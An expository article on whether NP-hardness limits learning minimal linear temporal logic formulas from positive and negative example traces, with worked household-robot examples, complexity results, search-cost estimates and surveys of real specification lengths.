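# Does worst-case hardness limit the inference of long human task rules?

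## What does it mean to infer a task rule from examples, and why ask for the smallest?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of steps, such as "the robot never spills" or "the robot does not pour tea until the tray is on the table". Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977, and engineers now use it to verify software and hardware and to plan robot motion. An LTL formula can serve as a task rule that is true of the ways of doing the task that a person would accept and false of the others.

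The two main ways to get such a formula are to have a person write it or to have an algorithm infer it from examples of good and bad behaviour, according to the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026). Inference is appealing because most people cannot write temporal logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) considers the user of a robot that picks up and delivers objects. The user knows what the robot should do and can tell an acceptable run from an unacceptable one, but could not write the difference as a formula. *LTL$_f$ Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in several fields. Programmers infer rules from records of program runs, control engineers infer them from the trajectories of machines,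 and AI researchers use the resulting formulas to guide or constrain a learning agent.

Many formulas fit any set of examples, so the algorithm needs a way to choose among them. Usually, it returns the smallest. Computer scientists have proved that finding the smallest formula is, in general, hard in a precise sense.

### Traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a basic fact that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". A trace is a recorded sequence of steps, each listing the propositions that hold at that step. Curly brackets enclose the facts that hold at one step, so {kitchen}{kitchen, wifi}{} is a trace of three steps, and neither fact holds at the third. Steps can be defined in different ways. Tumova and colleagues begin a new step whenever some proposition changes, and they mention sampling at fixed intervals as an alternative. Depending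 on the definition, the same afternoon of housework could yield a trace of ten steps or ten thousand.

Formulas combine propositions by means of "not", "and", "or" and four temporal operators.

| Operator | True at a step when | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| X a ("next") | there is a next step, and a is true there | X dry: the robot dries the plate at the next step |
| F a ("eventually") | a is true at this step or at some later one | F charge: the robot gets back to its charger at some point |
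| G a ("always") | a is true at this step and at every later one | G wifi: the robot stays within wifi range throughout |
| a U b ("until") | b is true at this step or at some later one, and a is true at every step before that | stir U boil: the robot stirs until the soup boils |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first step of the trace. Only X and U are strictly necessary, since "eventually a" is the same as "true U a", and "always a" is the same as "not eventually not a". The "until" of LTL is a little stronger than the everyday word, because "stir U boil" is false if the soup never boils, however long the robot stirs.

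Household tasks end, so the version of LTL for finite traces (LTLf) suits them better than classical LTL, which describes infinite runs. The same formula can mean quite different things in the two logics. Tumova and colleagues use G F kitchen for a robot that must keep returning to the kitchen forever. Over a finite trace, this formula is true exactly when the robot is in the kitchen at the last step, because "eventually kitchen" must hold at that step and there is no later one. The end of the trace also affects X. At the last step, "not X a" is true and "X not-a" is false, because there is no next step.

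### The tea rule

Suppose a robot has to serve tea. Let t mean that the robot places the tray, p that it pours and s that it spills. The person wants the tray in place before any pouring, wants the tea poured, and wants no spills. In LTL the rule is

(not-p U t) and F p and G not-s.

The rule has three clauses, which are short conditions joined by "and". The first has the standard form for putting events in order. It also requires the robot to place the tray at some point, for the reason given in the soup example. A trace whose only step is {t, p} satisfies the rule, because no pouring happens before the step in which the tray is placed. The first clause therefore requires the tray to be placed no later than the pouring, and requiring it strictly earlier would take a different formula.

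The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, the diagram that shows which operator applies to what. Each use of an operator or proposition is one node. The first clause has four nodes (not, p, U, t), the second has two, the third has three, and the two "and"s bring the total to 11. Neider and Gavran, in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, instead count distinct subformulas, so p, which occurs twice in the tea rule, counts once and the size is 10. Roy and Huang treat a negated proposition as a single node, which makes it 9. The gap is small for short rules but can be exponential for formulas that repeat large parts, so sizes from different papers are not always comparable.

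The rule's size does not depend on how long the task takes. Eleven nodes are enough whether the robot serves the tea in two steps or spends two thousand steps looking for the tray first.

Now the person shows the robot four traces. Two are acceptable:

- A = {t}{p}
- B = {}{t}{p}

and two are not:

- C = {p}{t}
- D = {}{p}{t}

In A, the robot places the tray and then pours. B is the same after one idle step. In C and D, the robot pours first. D satisfies the second and third clauses of the tea rule, since the robot pours and does not spill, but it fails the first because the robot pours at step two, before the tray arrives at step three.

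A sample is a set of positive (acceptable) and negative (unacceptable) traces, and a formula is consistent with the sample if it is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. The tea rule is consistent with this sample. In the learning problem, the learner receives only the labelled traces and must return a minimal formula, which is a consistent formula of the smallest size. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) gives a toy case in which {a}{b} is the only positive trace and {a}{a}{b} is the only negative one. No formula of size 1 separates them, because a is true at the start of both and b at the start of neither. X b, of size 2, does separate them, so it is minimal.

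This version of the problem needs negative traces. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that if every trace is positive, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which every trace satisfies.

### The formula that memorises the sample

The problem would be easy if the formula didn't have to be small. Neider and Gavran, who wrote one of the pioneering papers on the problem in 2018, describe a method that always succeeds as long as no trace is both positive and negative.

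For any positive trace u and negative trace v, there is a first step at which they differ, where some proposition holds in one trace and not in the other. Taking that proposition or its negation, whichever is true of u at that step, and putting enough X operators in front to reach the step gives a formula true of u and false of v. (With finite traces, the first difference may instead be that one trace stops and the other goes on. A formula for "there is another step", or its negation, then separates them.) For each positive trace, joining its formulas with "and" across all the negative traces gives a formula true of that trace and false of every negative one. Joining these formulas with "or" across all the positive traces gives a single formula true of every positive trace and false of every negative one.

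For the tea sample the recipe goes as follows. A differs from both C and D at the first step, where only A has the tray, so both pairs give t. B differs from C at the first step, where only C has pouring, which gives not-p. B and D both begin with an idle step and differ at the second, where B has the tray: X t. The whole formula is

(t and t) or (not-p and X t).

This formula is consistent with all four traces but useless as a rule for serving tea. It says that either the tray comes at step one, or it comes at step two and no pouring happens at step one. A robot that waits two steps and then does everything correctly, {}{}{t}{p}, breaks this rule, but a robot that places the tray and then spills the tea without pouring any, {t}{s}, satisfies it. The formula records when the tray happened to arrive in the examples. Neider and Gavran call this overfitting, the usual machine learning term for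 fitting the accidents of the data.

The order of the two connectives matters. Neider and Roy print the recipe with them reversed, using "and" across the positive traces and "or" across the negative ones. On the tea sample, that version gives (t or t) and (not-p or X t), which is false of B even though B is an acceptable trace.

On four short traces, the correct recipe produces a formula of only nine nodes, fewer than the tea rule has, so asking for the smallest formula does not yet rule it out. But 100 positive and 100 negative traces of 50 steps each make 10,000 pairs, and a single pair can need up to 51 nodes, so the formula can grow to about half a million nodes. The tea rule still has 11 nodes, and it fits all the traces if the person labelled them by that rule. A minimal formula then never has more than 11 nodes, however many traces the person adds. Once there are too many examples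 to list in 11 nodes, the learner's formula has to exploit some regularity in them.

The other argument for asking for the smallest formula is readability. Neider and Gavran expect people to read the output, and they believe that small formulas are easier to understand than large ones. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, let their learner misclassify a limited share of the traces if this keeps the formula short, because they consider a larger formula with no errors harder to understand and so less useful.

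Asking for the smallest formula does not always settle which rule to infer, because one sample can have several minimal formulas that agree on every trace the person supplied but disagree on others. Neider and Gavran express no preference among them and leave the question for later work.

### What "NP-hard" means

The obvious way to find a minimal formula is to try all formulas of size 1, then all of size 2, and so on until one fits, but the number of formulas grows quickly with size. With the three propositions of the tea example, the four temporal operators and "not", "and" and "or", there are 75 formulas of size 3, about 244,000 of size 7 and about 1.3 billion of size 11. Around this size, each extra node multiplies the count by nearly nine. Many of these formulas are equivalent to others, as "t and p" is to "p and t", and a good program skips a lot of the duplicates, but the growth remains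 exponential.

Mascle and colleagues bound the running time of this naive search for a version of LTL without "until" or negation. The time is at most proportional to (4m + 20)^k × n × ℓ, where m is the number of different letters that can appear in a trace (each step carries exactly one), k is the size of the formula, n is the number of traces and ℓ is the length of the longest. The bound grows linearly with the number and length of the traces but exponentially with the size of the formula, so long rules are a much bigger problem for this method than long tasks.

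Neider and Gavran's learner avoids listing formulas one by one by translating the question "is there a consistent formula of size n?" into a large propositional formula. It gives this to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a propositional formula true, and raises n by one until the answer is yes. The search is certain to stop because the memorising formula always exists. A learner that guarantees a minimal formula if it finishes is called an exact learner. Could a better exact learner avoid the exponential cost?

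Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast algorithm. NP is the class in which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not there is a fast way to find one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but takes seconds to check. Rule learning is similar, because finding a candidate formula is hard but checking it is easy. To check a candidate, a computer fills in a table with the truth value of each part of the formula at each step of each trace, beginning with the smallest parts. For the tea rule and its four traces, the table has 11 × 10 = 110 entries.

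NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. There are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and an algorithm can translate any of them into any other, so a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for all. The wider term "NP-hard" covers any problem at least this hard, including problems that ask for an object rather than a yes or no. Mascle and colleagues proved that deciding whether there is a consistent formula with at most k nodes is NP-complete for many versions of LTL, so producing a minimal formula is NP-hard for those versions.

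A result of this kind is weaker than it may sound, in three respects.

The hardness result is conditional on P and NP being different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has yet proved. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that they differ at 96% in November 2026, after lowering it from 97% to 95% a few weeks earlier (Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

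NP-hardness also doesn't mean that the running time has to be fully exponential. Until recently, many researchers assumed that it did for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about propositional formulas. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by giving an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. This may make no practical difference. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm in the same month, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Theorems about running time describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they can be true and important without bearing on any input that anyone will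 ever have.

The last respect matters most for task rules. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input, but the slow inputs may be rare, peculiar, or much larger than those that arise in practice. SAT is the standard example. It was the first problem shown to be NP-complete, yet modern solvers handle formulas with millions of variables, as Neider and Gavran note, and their own learner relies on this ability.

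Although finding a minimal formula is hard, a machine may still be able to infer the rule for serving tea, or for running a kitchen. The tea rule has 11 nodes, and a proof about formulas of unbounded size might not apply to rules that short. Is the problem still hard for rules as short as the ones people have in mind? Where it is, a heuristic learner can quickly return some formula consistent with the examples, without knowing whether a smaller one exists. What does the user lose by accepting that answer? People ask for the smallest formula because it cannot be a mere list of examples once the sample is large, and because they can read it. Neither reason shows that the smallest formula is the rule the person meant, and if it often is not, the difficulty of finding it matters less.

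## What do the hardness theorems prove, and do they cover short rules?

Several theorems show that finding the smallest formula is NP-hard. They differ in which operators a formula may use and in what a trace looks like, and these details determine whether a theorem applies to an 11-node rule for serving tea.

### Which versions of the problem are hard

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Mascle and colleagues study formulas that use X, F, G, "and" and "or", without negation or "until". Their traces are finite and have exactly one letter at each step, so the letters act as mutually exclusive propositions. Each subset of the five operators gives a version of the learning problem, for 32 in total. In each version, the question is again whether some consistent formula has at most k nodes. The difficulty can depend on whether the number of letters is fixed or grows with the input.

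| Operators available | Same few letters for every sample | Number of letters grows |
|---|---|---|
| Any of X, F, G, but neither "and" nor "or" | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Only "and", "or" or both | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| G and "and" | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| F and "or" | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Any set that contains X together with "and" or "or" | NP-complete from two letters | NP-complete |
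| Any set that contains F with "and", or G with "or" | NP-complete from three letters | NP-complete |

With a small, fixed set of letters, 13 of the 32 versions have a fast exact algorithm because their formulas can express so little. For example, if a formula may use only X, F and G, every formula that some trace can satisfy is equivalent to a row of X's followed by a, F a, G a or F G a, for some letter a. With three letters and traces of 50 steps, a learner can try all 600 candidates. But none of the 13 versions can express "a happens at some point, and so does b". Rules that join clauses of this kind need one of the NP-complete versions.

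The tea rule falls outside this classification because it contains negation and "until". Mascle and colleagues show that the versions with F and "and" but without X stay NP-hard when formulas may also use negation, and they leave "until" for later work. Bordais, Neider and Roy cover both in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas* (2025), in a slightly different setting. Their traces are infinite, several propositions can hold at one step, and the size of a formula is its number of distinct subformulas. They consider 14 operators that join two formulas, of which ten are logical, such as "and", "or" and "implies", and four are temporal ("until" and its relatives). If formulas may use any of these without limit, learning is NP-complete, whichever other operators are available, so the result covers the full logic of the tea rule.

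Bordais and colleagues also find an easy case that is more useful than the 13 above. Formulas in this case may contain any number of X's, F's and G's, at most n of the ten logical connectives, and none of the four temporal ones, where n is the same for all samples. An exact algorithm then runs in polynomial time and needs very little memory. Rows of X, F and G again collapse to a few shapes, so the number of candidates without any connective is roughly the number of propositions times the permitted size. Each connective multiplies the number of combinations, but the total stays polynomial because n is constant.

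The tea rule contains two "and"s and one "until", so it falls just outside this case. Bordais and colleagues conjecture that allowing a fixed number of "until"s would not change the result. In their hardness proofs for LTL, however, the number of connectives in the smallest formula grows in proportion to the input. A rule with few clauses is therefore easier to infer than "NP-hard" alone suggests, even if one of its clauses depends on much later events.

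### A covering puzzle in the form of traces

Most of the hardness proofs in both papers start from the hitting set problem, a classic NP-complete problem. Given a list of sets of numbers and a limit k, the task is to decide whether some choice of at most k numbers includes at least one member of every set. For example, an organiser might need to know whether k invitations are enough to have someone from every committee.

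An example by Bordais and colleagues includes the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 4}. Suppose the puzzle is to choose at most two numbers so that each of these sets contains at least one of them. No single number is in all three sets, but choosing 1 and 4 works. The simplest of the reductions by Mascle and colleagues turns this puzzle into a sample with five letters, a1, a2, a3, a4 and b. Each set becomes a positive trace of four steps, where step i has the letter ai if the set contains i, and b otherwise. The only negative trace has b at every step.

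| Label | Set | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | {1, 2, 3} | a1 | a2 | a3 | b |
| Positive | {2, 4} | b | a2 | b | a4 |
| Positive | {1, 4} | a1 | b | b | a4 |
| Negative | (none) | b | b | b | b |

The hitting set {1, 4} gives the four-node formula F(a1 or a4), which is true of all three positive traces and false of the negative one. In general, a hitting set of k numbers gives a formula with k letters, k − 1 "or"s and one F, so its size is 2k nodes.

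For the reduction to work, a small formula must also yield a small hitting set. A formula with L letters needs at least L − 1 connectives to join them, so a formula of at most 2k nodes mentions at most k letters. Suppose those letters miss one of the sets, say {2, 4}. The trace for {2, 4} then contains only b's, which the negative trace has at the same steps, and letters that do not occur in the formula. Without negation, letters missing from the formula cannot help make any part of it true, so any part that holds in this trace also holds in the negative trace. The formula therefore fails to separate the two. So the letters in any consistent formula of size at most 2k form a hitting set of at most k numbers. Anyone with a fast exact learner could solve hitting set by writing the puzzle as traces, running the learner and reading off the letters.

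A teacher would be unlikely to give a sample like the one in this reduction. It has one more letter than the traces have steps, each letter other than b can occur at only one step, and the single negative trace contains nothing of interest. The puzzle also has four solutions of two numbers, so the sample has at least four minimal formulas, and the traces give no reason to prefer one over another.

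Allowing negation would break this particular construction, because F not-b has three nodes and separates the two sides for any sets. Bordais and colleagues fix this by using two propositions for each number, one that holds when the number is in the set and one that holds when it is not. The smallest formula for the example is then "a1 or a4", and a hitting set of size k corresponds to a formula of size 2k − 1. Their proof still works with negation, "until" or any other operator, because a formula has the same truth value on any two traces that agree on every proposition it mentions. The same propositions hold at every step of these traces, so the learner only has to choose which propositions to mention, not work out their order or timing. A different proof, using traces that change, is needed when "until" is the only connective, because "a U b" means the same as b on an unchanging trace.

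### With few letters, the hard rules are long

A reduction with only two or three letters cannot give every number in the puzzle its own letter, so it has to encode the numbers in the positions or lengths of parts of the trace. This makes the formulas much longer.

Mascle and colleagues give an example for the versions with F and "and" but without X, over three letters. The puzzle has three numbers and two sets, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Since 3 is in both sets, choosing it solves the puzzle. Each number becomes a block of alternating a's and b's, with c's between the blocks, and a negative trace has a slightly shorter block wherever its set contains the number. A formula can detect a missing pair of letters at the end of a block only by spelling out nearly the whole block. The paper's bounds put the smallest consistent formula at between 60 and 95 nodes, and the positive trace has 76 steps.

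The same construction produces much larger numbers for a puzzle that takes some effort to solve. With 50 numbers and a smallest hitting set of ten, the positive trace has 15,351 steps, and every consistent formula has at least 9,060 nodes. The reduction for X and "and" over two letters also produces long rules. The formula needs a chain of X operators to reach the last step of the trace, so it always has more nodes than the trace has steps.

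These constructions prove that no fast algorithm handles every sample over three letters, unless P equals NP. They do not produce any difficult sample whose smallest formula has 11 nodes. Another construction might produce difficult samples with smaller formulas, but the running time of exhaustive search limits how small those formulas can be.

### Settling for nearly the smallest

A learner might avoid the hardness by using an approximation algorithm, which guarantees a formula at most, say, twice the minimal size.

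For formulas with only X and "and", Mascle and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose output is always less than three times the minimal size. Such a formula is in effect a list of steps with the letter required at each. If the list has w entries and the last step is L, the formula has L + 2(w − 1) nodes. For example, requiring a at step 2 and b at step 5 takes 5 + 2 = 7 nodes. The algorithm tries every possible last step, each time repeatedly adding the step that rules out the most remaining negative traces, and keeps the smallest formula it finds. When it tries the last step L of a minimal formula, its list has at most L entries, so its formula has at most 3L − 2 nodes, while the minimal formula has at least L.

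The factor of three may not be the best possible, but Mascle and colleagues prove that fast algorithms cannot get arbitrarily close to the minimum for this version unless P equals NP. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2021), the conference paper that grew into the longer one, wrongly stated that no fast algorithm could do better than a factor of about log n, where n is the number of negative traces. The longer paper withdraws this claim. The old proof showed only that it is hard to minimise the number of steps on the list, and it left out the X's needed to reach the last step, which also count towards the size.

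For F and "and", if the number of letters can grow, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below roughly the natural logarithm of n unless P equals NP, even with a single positive trace. With 1,000 negative traces the logarithm is 6.9, so when the shortest rule has 11 nodes, an algorithm could not guarantee much better than 76. A rule that long would be of little use to a person who wants to read it. For most of the other hard versions, including those that combine F, G, "and" and "or", Mascle and colleagues offer no guarantee.

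These theorems still apply only to the worst-case sample. A heuristic learner with no guarantee may return the smallest formula nearly every time, and we can find out only by measuring how often it does.

### What exhaustive search costs for a short rule

Mascle and colleagues give a bound of (4m + 20)^k × n × ℓ for the naive search, with m letters, k nodes, n traces and ℓ steps. A formula with at most k nodes is a tree in which every node has at most two branches, and there are at most 4^k such shapes. Each node carries one of the m letters or one of the five operators, so there are at most (m + 5)^k ways to label a shape. This gives at most (4m + 20)^k formulas, and the learner has to fill in n × ℓ truth values for each one.

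For three letters the first factor is 32^k, and for ten letters it is 60^k. These numbers greatly overstate the work, because most trees with k nodes are not formulas. In a formula, an "and" must have two branches, an F must have one and a letter must have none. The last column of the table below gives the number of actual formulas over the same five operators.

| Letters | Size up to | Bound | Actual number of formulas |
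|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3.4 × 10^7 | 1,731 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 437,592 |
| 3 | 11 | 3.6 × 10^16 | about 137 million |
| 10 | 5 | 7.8 × 10^8 | 22,010 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.7 × 10^14 | about 19 million |
| 10 | 11 | 3.6 × 10^19 | about 20 billion |

At size 8 with three letters, the bound is too high by a factor of about 2.5 million. Fijalkow and Lagarde remark in a footnote that the number of formulas over two letters grows roughly like 7^k, compared with 28^k in the bound. The same calculation gives about 7.9^k for three letters and 11.9^k for ten. The growth is still exponential, but the difference determines whether a search for an 11-node rule is infeasible or just slow.

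The tea rule also needs negation and "until", which raises the number of formulas with up to 11 nodes to about 1.5 billion. If the sample has 200 traces of 50 steps each, every formula needs a table of 10,000 entries. A computer that fills in a billion entries a second would finish the whole search in about four hours. Skipping equivalent formulas would shorten it considerably.

For longer tasks, the search takes eight hours with traces of 100 steps and about a day and a half with traces of 450 steps. Adding one node to the rule slows the search as much as that ninefold increase in trace length. For a rule with 20 nodes, the naive search would take over 100,000 years.

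The bound also restricts which samples can be hard. If every sample uses the same few letters and the smallest formula never exceeds some constant size, the running time is proportional to the number and length of the traces. If the formula's size grows logarithmically with the size of the sample, the time is still polynomial. Any family of samples over a fixed set of letters that makes exhaustive search take more than polynomial time must therefore have smallest formulas that grow faster than logarithmically, so the long formulas in the reductions are at least partly necessary.

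### When the robot has many propositions

So far the number of letters has been small. A household robot may have hundreds of propositions to choose from, one for each object, room and appliance state, while the person's rule mentions only three. Does a short rule still help?

Parameterised complexity theory deals with such questions by measuring running time in terms of both the size of the input and a second number, called the parameter, which is expected to be small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) × N^c, where N is the size of the input, k is the parameter, f can be any function, however fast it grows, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. Any faster-than-polynomial growth then comes only from k, so the algorithm handles large inputs well when k is small.

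The parameter here is the size of the formula, k. For three letters, exhaustive search takes time at most 32^k × n × ℓ, which has the required form, so learning over any fixed set of letters is fixed-parameter tractable. When the number of letters m is part of the input, the bound no longer has that form, because the factor (4m + 20)^k raises m to a power that depends on k. The time is still polynomial for each fixed k, but the degree of the polynomial grows with k.

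A better algorithm for this case is unlikely to exist, because hitting set reduces to learning. Hitting set, with the size of the hitting set as parameter, is known to be hard for a class of problems called W[2], and most researchers believe that no W[2]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. The reduction turns a hitting set of size k into a formula of size 2k, which depends only on k, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for learning would also give one for hitting set. Learning is therefore W[2]-hard when the number of letters can grow, at least for negation-free formulas that may use F and "or". The variant by Bordais and colleagues, with formulas of size 2k − 1, extends this result to the full logic with negation and "until".

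This conclusion is derived from the published reductions. Mascle and colleagues do not draw it, and they list the problem's parameterised complexity as a question for future work. The conclusion also depends on the unproven belief about W[2]-hard problems.

The practical effect is milder than "hard even for small k" may suggest. A formula of 11 nodes can contain at most six propositions, because joining six takes five connectives. The number of candidates therefore grows at most like the sixth power of the number of propositions. Going from 10 propositions to 100 can multiply the search by up to a million, so a four-hour search could take centuries. For a rule of five nodes, which can contain at most three propositions, the factor is at most a thousand.

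Someone who knows the task can often spare the learner this difficulty by saying which propositions might matter. If a person says that a rule about tea concerns the tray, the pouring and the spilling, the robot can ignore the state of the washing machine, and the problem is back to three propositions. The reduction shows that without such advice, it is hard for the learner to pick a few relevant facts out of many when every positive trace offers several candidates.

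### Does NP-hardness explain why learners are slow?

In *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), Raha, Roy and colleagues observe that the learners available at the time did not scale beyond small formulas and often ran out of time without returning anything. They cite the NP-hardness of finding a minimal formula as "explaining the difficulties found in practice".

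The experiments by Raha and colleagues are a good test of this remark. Some of the samples come from two rules about a robot that must visit three regions, in any order under one rule and in a given order under the other. Both rules have eight nodes, and the traces have ten steps. They report that formulas of this size already challenge the two older learners in the comparison, which must search through every formula up to size eight.

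But there are few formulas to search up to size eight. Three propositions give about 3.5 million, counting a negated proposition as one node and leaving out "until", which the experiments excluded. For 200 traces of ten steps, a computer that fills in a billion table entries a second would finish the exhaustive search in seven seconds, and the experiments allowed each learner 15 minutes. With 100,000 traces, the most in any of these samples, the search would take about an hour, but only because the data are 500 times larger. No NP-hardness theorem implies that the problem is difficult at this scale. If a learner performs poorly there, the more likely causes are its method and its implementation, such as the work of translating the whole sample into a propositional formula for a SAT solver.

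Exhaustive search becomes impractical for slightly longer rules. Raha and colleagues extend the two rules to five regions, which brings them to 14 nodes. With five propositions, there are about 25 trillion formulas up to that size, and the same exhaustive search on 200 traces would take a year and a half. Their measured running times follow the same pattern, rising almost linearly with the number of traces and almost exponentially with the size of the rule. NP-hardness gives a reason to think that no cleverer exact learner can avoid rapid growth in running time on every sample as the rules get longer, but it doesn't establish the size at which this growth becomes a problem.

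It also does not show that these samples are hard. They come from plain rules about visiting regions, and nobody has shown that they encode anything like a covering problem. On the samples for visiting five regions in any order, Raha and colleagues' heuristic learner found the original 14-node rule in 0.7 seconds on average, then searched for a smaller one for the rest of its 15-minute limit.

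## How long are the rules that people write for tasks?

Exhaustive search can find a rule of 11 nodes over three propositions but not one of 20 nodes, so how much the exponential growth of the search matters in practice depends on how long task rules are. Nobody can measure the length of a rule in a person's head, but people have written thousands of rules for software, robots and learning agents, and researchers have counted and classified many of them.

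### Single requirements

*Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) surveyed 555 requirements written for tools that check a model of a system against a formula. The requirements came from at least 35 sources, including papers, other researchers and student projects, and covered systems such as communication protocols, avionics and databases. Dwyer and colleagues suspected that people use only a small part of what temporal logic can express. They had drawn up a short list of patterns, which are templates with blanks for propositions, and checked by hand whether each requirement fitted one. They found that 511 requirements (92%) did, and that three patterns made up 80% of the sample. About 80% of the requirements applied to the whole run of the system, and the rest only to part of it, such as the time between two events.

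Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, did the same for mobile robots. They built a catalogue of 22 patterns, starting from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature, and tested it on 1,251 formal specifications, nearly all from Spectra, an environment for developing robot software. The catalogue covers 1,154 of the 1,251, again 92%. This figure is somewhat inflated, because only 424 of the 1,216 Spectra specifications matched at first, and Menghi and colleagues then added patterns for many of the others. But the added patterns are short too. About two thirds of the Spectra specifications are simple reactions, in which one event requires another at the same step or the next.

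The table gives the size of some patterns from both surveys, counting "implies" as one operator.

| Pattern | Formula | Size | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever a happens, b happens then or later | G(a implies F b) | 5 | 245 of 555 requirements |
| a always holds | G a | 2 | 119 of 555 |
| a never happens | G not-a | 3 | 85 of 555 |
| a happens at some point | F a | 2 | 26 of 555 |
| b does not happen until a has happened | F b implies (not-b U (a and not-b)) | 10 | 26 of 555 |
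| Whenever a happens, b happens at the same step | G(a implies b) | 4 | 318 of 1,216 robot specifications |
| Whenever a happens, b happens at the next step | G(a implies X b) | 5 | 482 of 1,216 |

The frequencies for the 555 requirements include those that apply to only part of a run, which need longer formulas. Of all 555 requirements, 73% (404) apply to the whole run and fit a template of at most five nodes. Some of their formulas will be longer than the template, because a blank can hold a combination of propositions, such as "the door is open and the alarm is off".

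A more recent count supports the same conclusion. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) examines four sets of requirements written with FRET, a tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. In one set, 38 of the 42 requirements had no scope, meaning they were not limited to part of a run.

Some exceptions look simple in English. Dwyer and colleagues describe an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. The LTL formula for this rule has 40 nodes but uses only three propositions. LTL has no counter, so the formula has to spell out every arrival and departure. Each further arrival it permits adds 15 nodes.

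The length can also depend on what the speaker meant. Menghi and colleagues discuss the requirement that a robot visit the kitchen and the office. If the order does not matter, "F kitchen and F office" is enough, with five nodes. If the robot must not enter the office before the kitchen, they write

F(kitchen and F office) and (not-office U kitchen),

which has ten. The formula "(not-office U kitchen) and F office" means the same and has seven, so the size of a written formula is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. Such ambiguity is common. When two of the researchers independently matched 436 plain-language requirements to patterns, they could express 370 of them but agreed on an unambiguous reading for only 112.

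### Tasks for learning agents

Reinforcement learning researchers, who train agents by trial and error, now use LTL formulas as instructions. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) brings together four simulated environments with 4 to 12 propositions each. In one, the agent moves around a grid of letters, and in another, a robot arm has to reach coloured zones. Nearly all the finite tasks in these two environments have 10 to 26 nodes. One of the longest requires the agent to avoid four letters throughout, reach g, reach h and later i, and, after any visit to h, stay away from f until it has reached g. A task that only requires reaching eight letters in order has 23 nodes. Many of these tasks are therefore too long for exhaustive search.

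Datasets for translating English into LTL tend to contain shorter formulas. GLTL, one of several compared in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), has 11,109 pairs of commands and formulas, but only 37 different formulas over four propositions. A typical command is to enter the blue or red room and then go to the green one, and its formula has seven nodes. Of the 1,000 robot tasks in *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), 365 need at most two propositions, 440 need three or four, and 195 need more. The formula for "Pick up bottle 3 from kitchen 2 but never enter living room 1" has three propositions and eight nodes.

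At least one dataset is an exception, with formulas clearly longer than those in GLTL. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) uses a training set of 200 instructions whose formulas have a median length of 167 characters, with operators nested up to eight deep. Character counts do not convert exactly into node counts, because proposition names vary in length. The formulas are generated, so they are weak evidence about what users would ask for.

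### Many steps or many subtasks

Researchers call a task "long-horizon" if it takes many time steps or if it has many subtasks. These two properties have very different effects on the length of the rule.

A rule can be short even if the task takes many time steps, as the tea rule showed. An extreme case is the JAXOLOTL task F G red, which requires the agent to reach a red zone at some point and stay there forever. The run never ends, but the rule has three nodes.

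Subtasks do lengthen it. "Do a1, then a2, and so on up to ar" becomes

F(a1 and F(a2 and … F ar)).

Each of the r subtasks contributes one F and one proposition, and r − 1 "and"s join them, so the formula has 3r − 1 nodes. A formula for three subtasks has 8 nodes and one for five has 14, which are the sizes of the region-visiting rules that Raha and colleagues used to test learners. A formula for ten subtasks has 29 nodes.

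This is the loosest reading of "then", and stricter readings need longer rules. The loosest reading allows the robot to do two subtasks at the same step if the environment permits it, or to do a2 before a1 as long as it does a2 again after a1.

| Rule for r subtasks | Nodes | 3 subtasks | 10 subtasks | 32 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do all of them, in any order | 3r − 1 | 8 | 29 | 95 |
| Do them in order | 3r − 1 | 8 | 29 | 95 |
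| Do them in order, each at a later step than the last | 4r − 2 | 10 | 38 | 126 |
| Do them in order, and none before its predecessor | 5r − 3 | 12 | 47 | 157 |

The growth is only linear, but each extra node multiplies the number of candidate formulas. With ten propositions, one for each subtask, there are about 6 × 10^31 formulas of 29 nodes.

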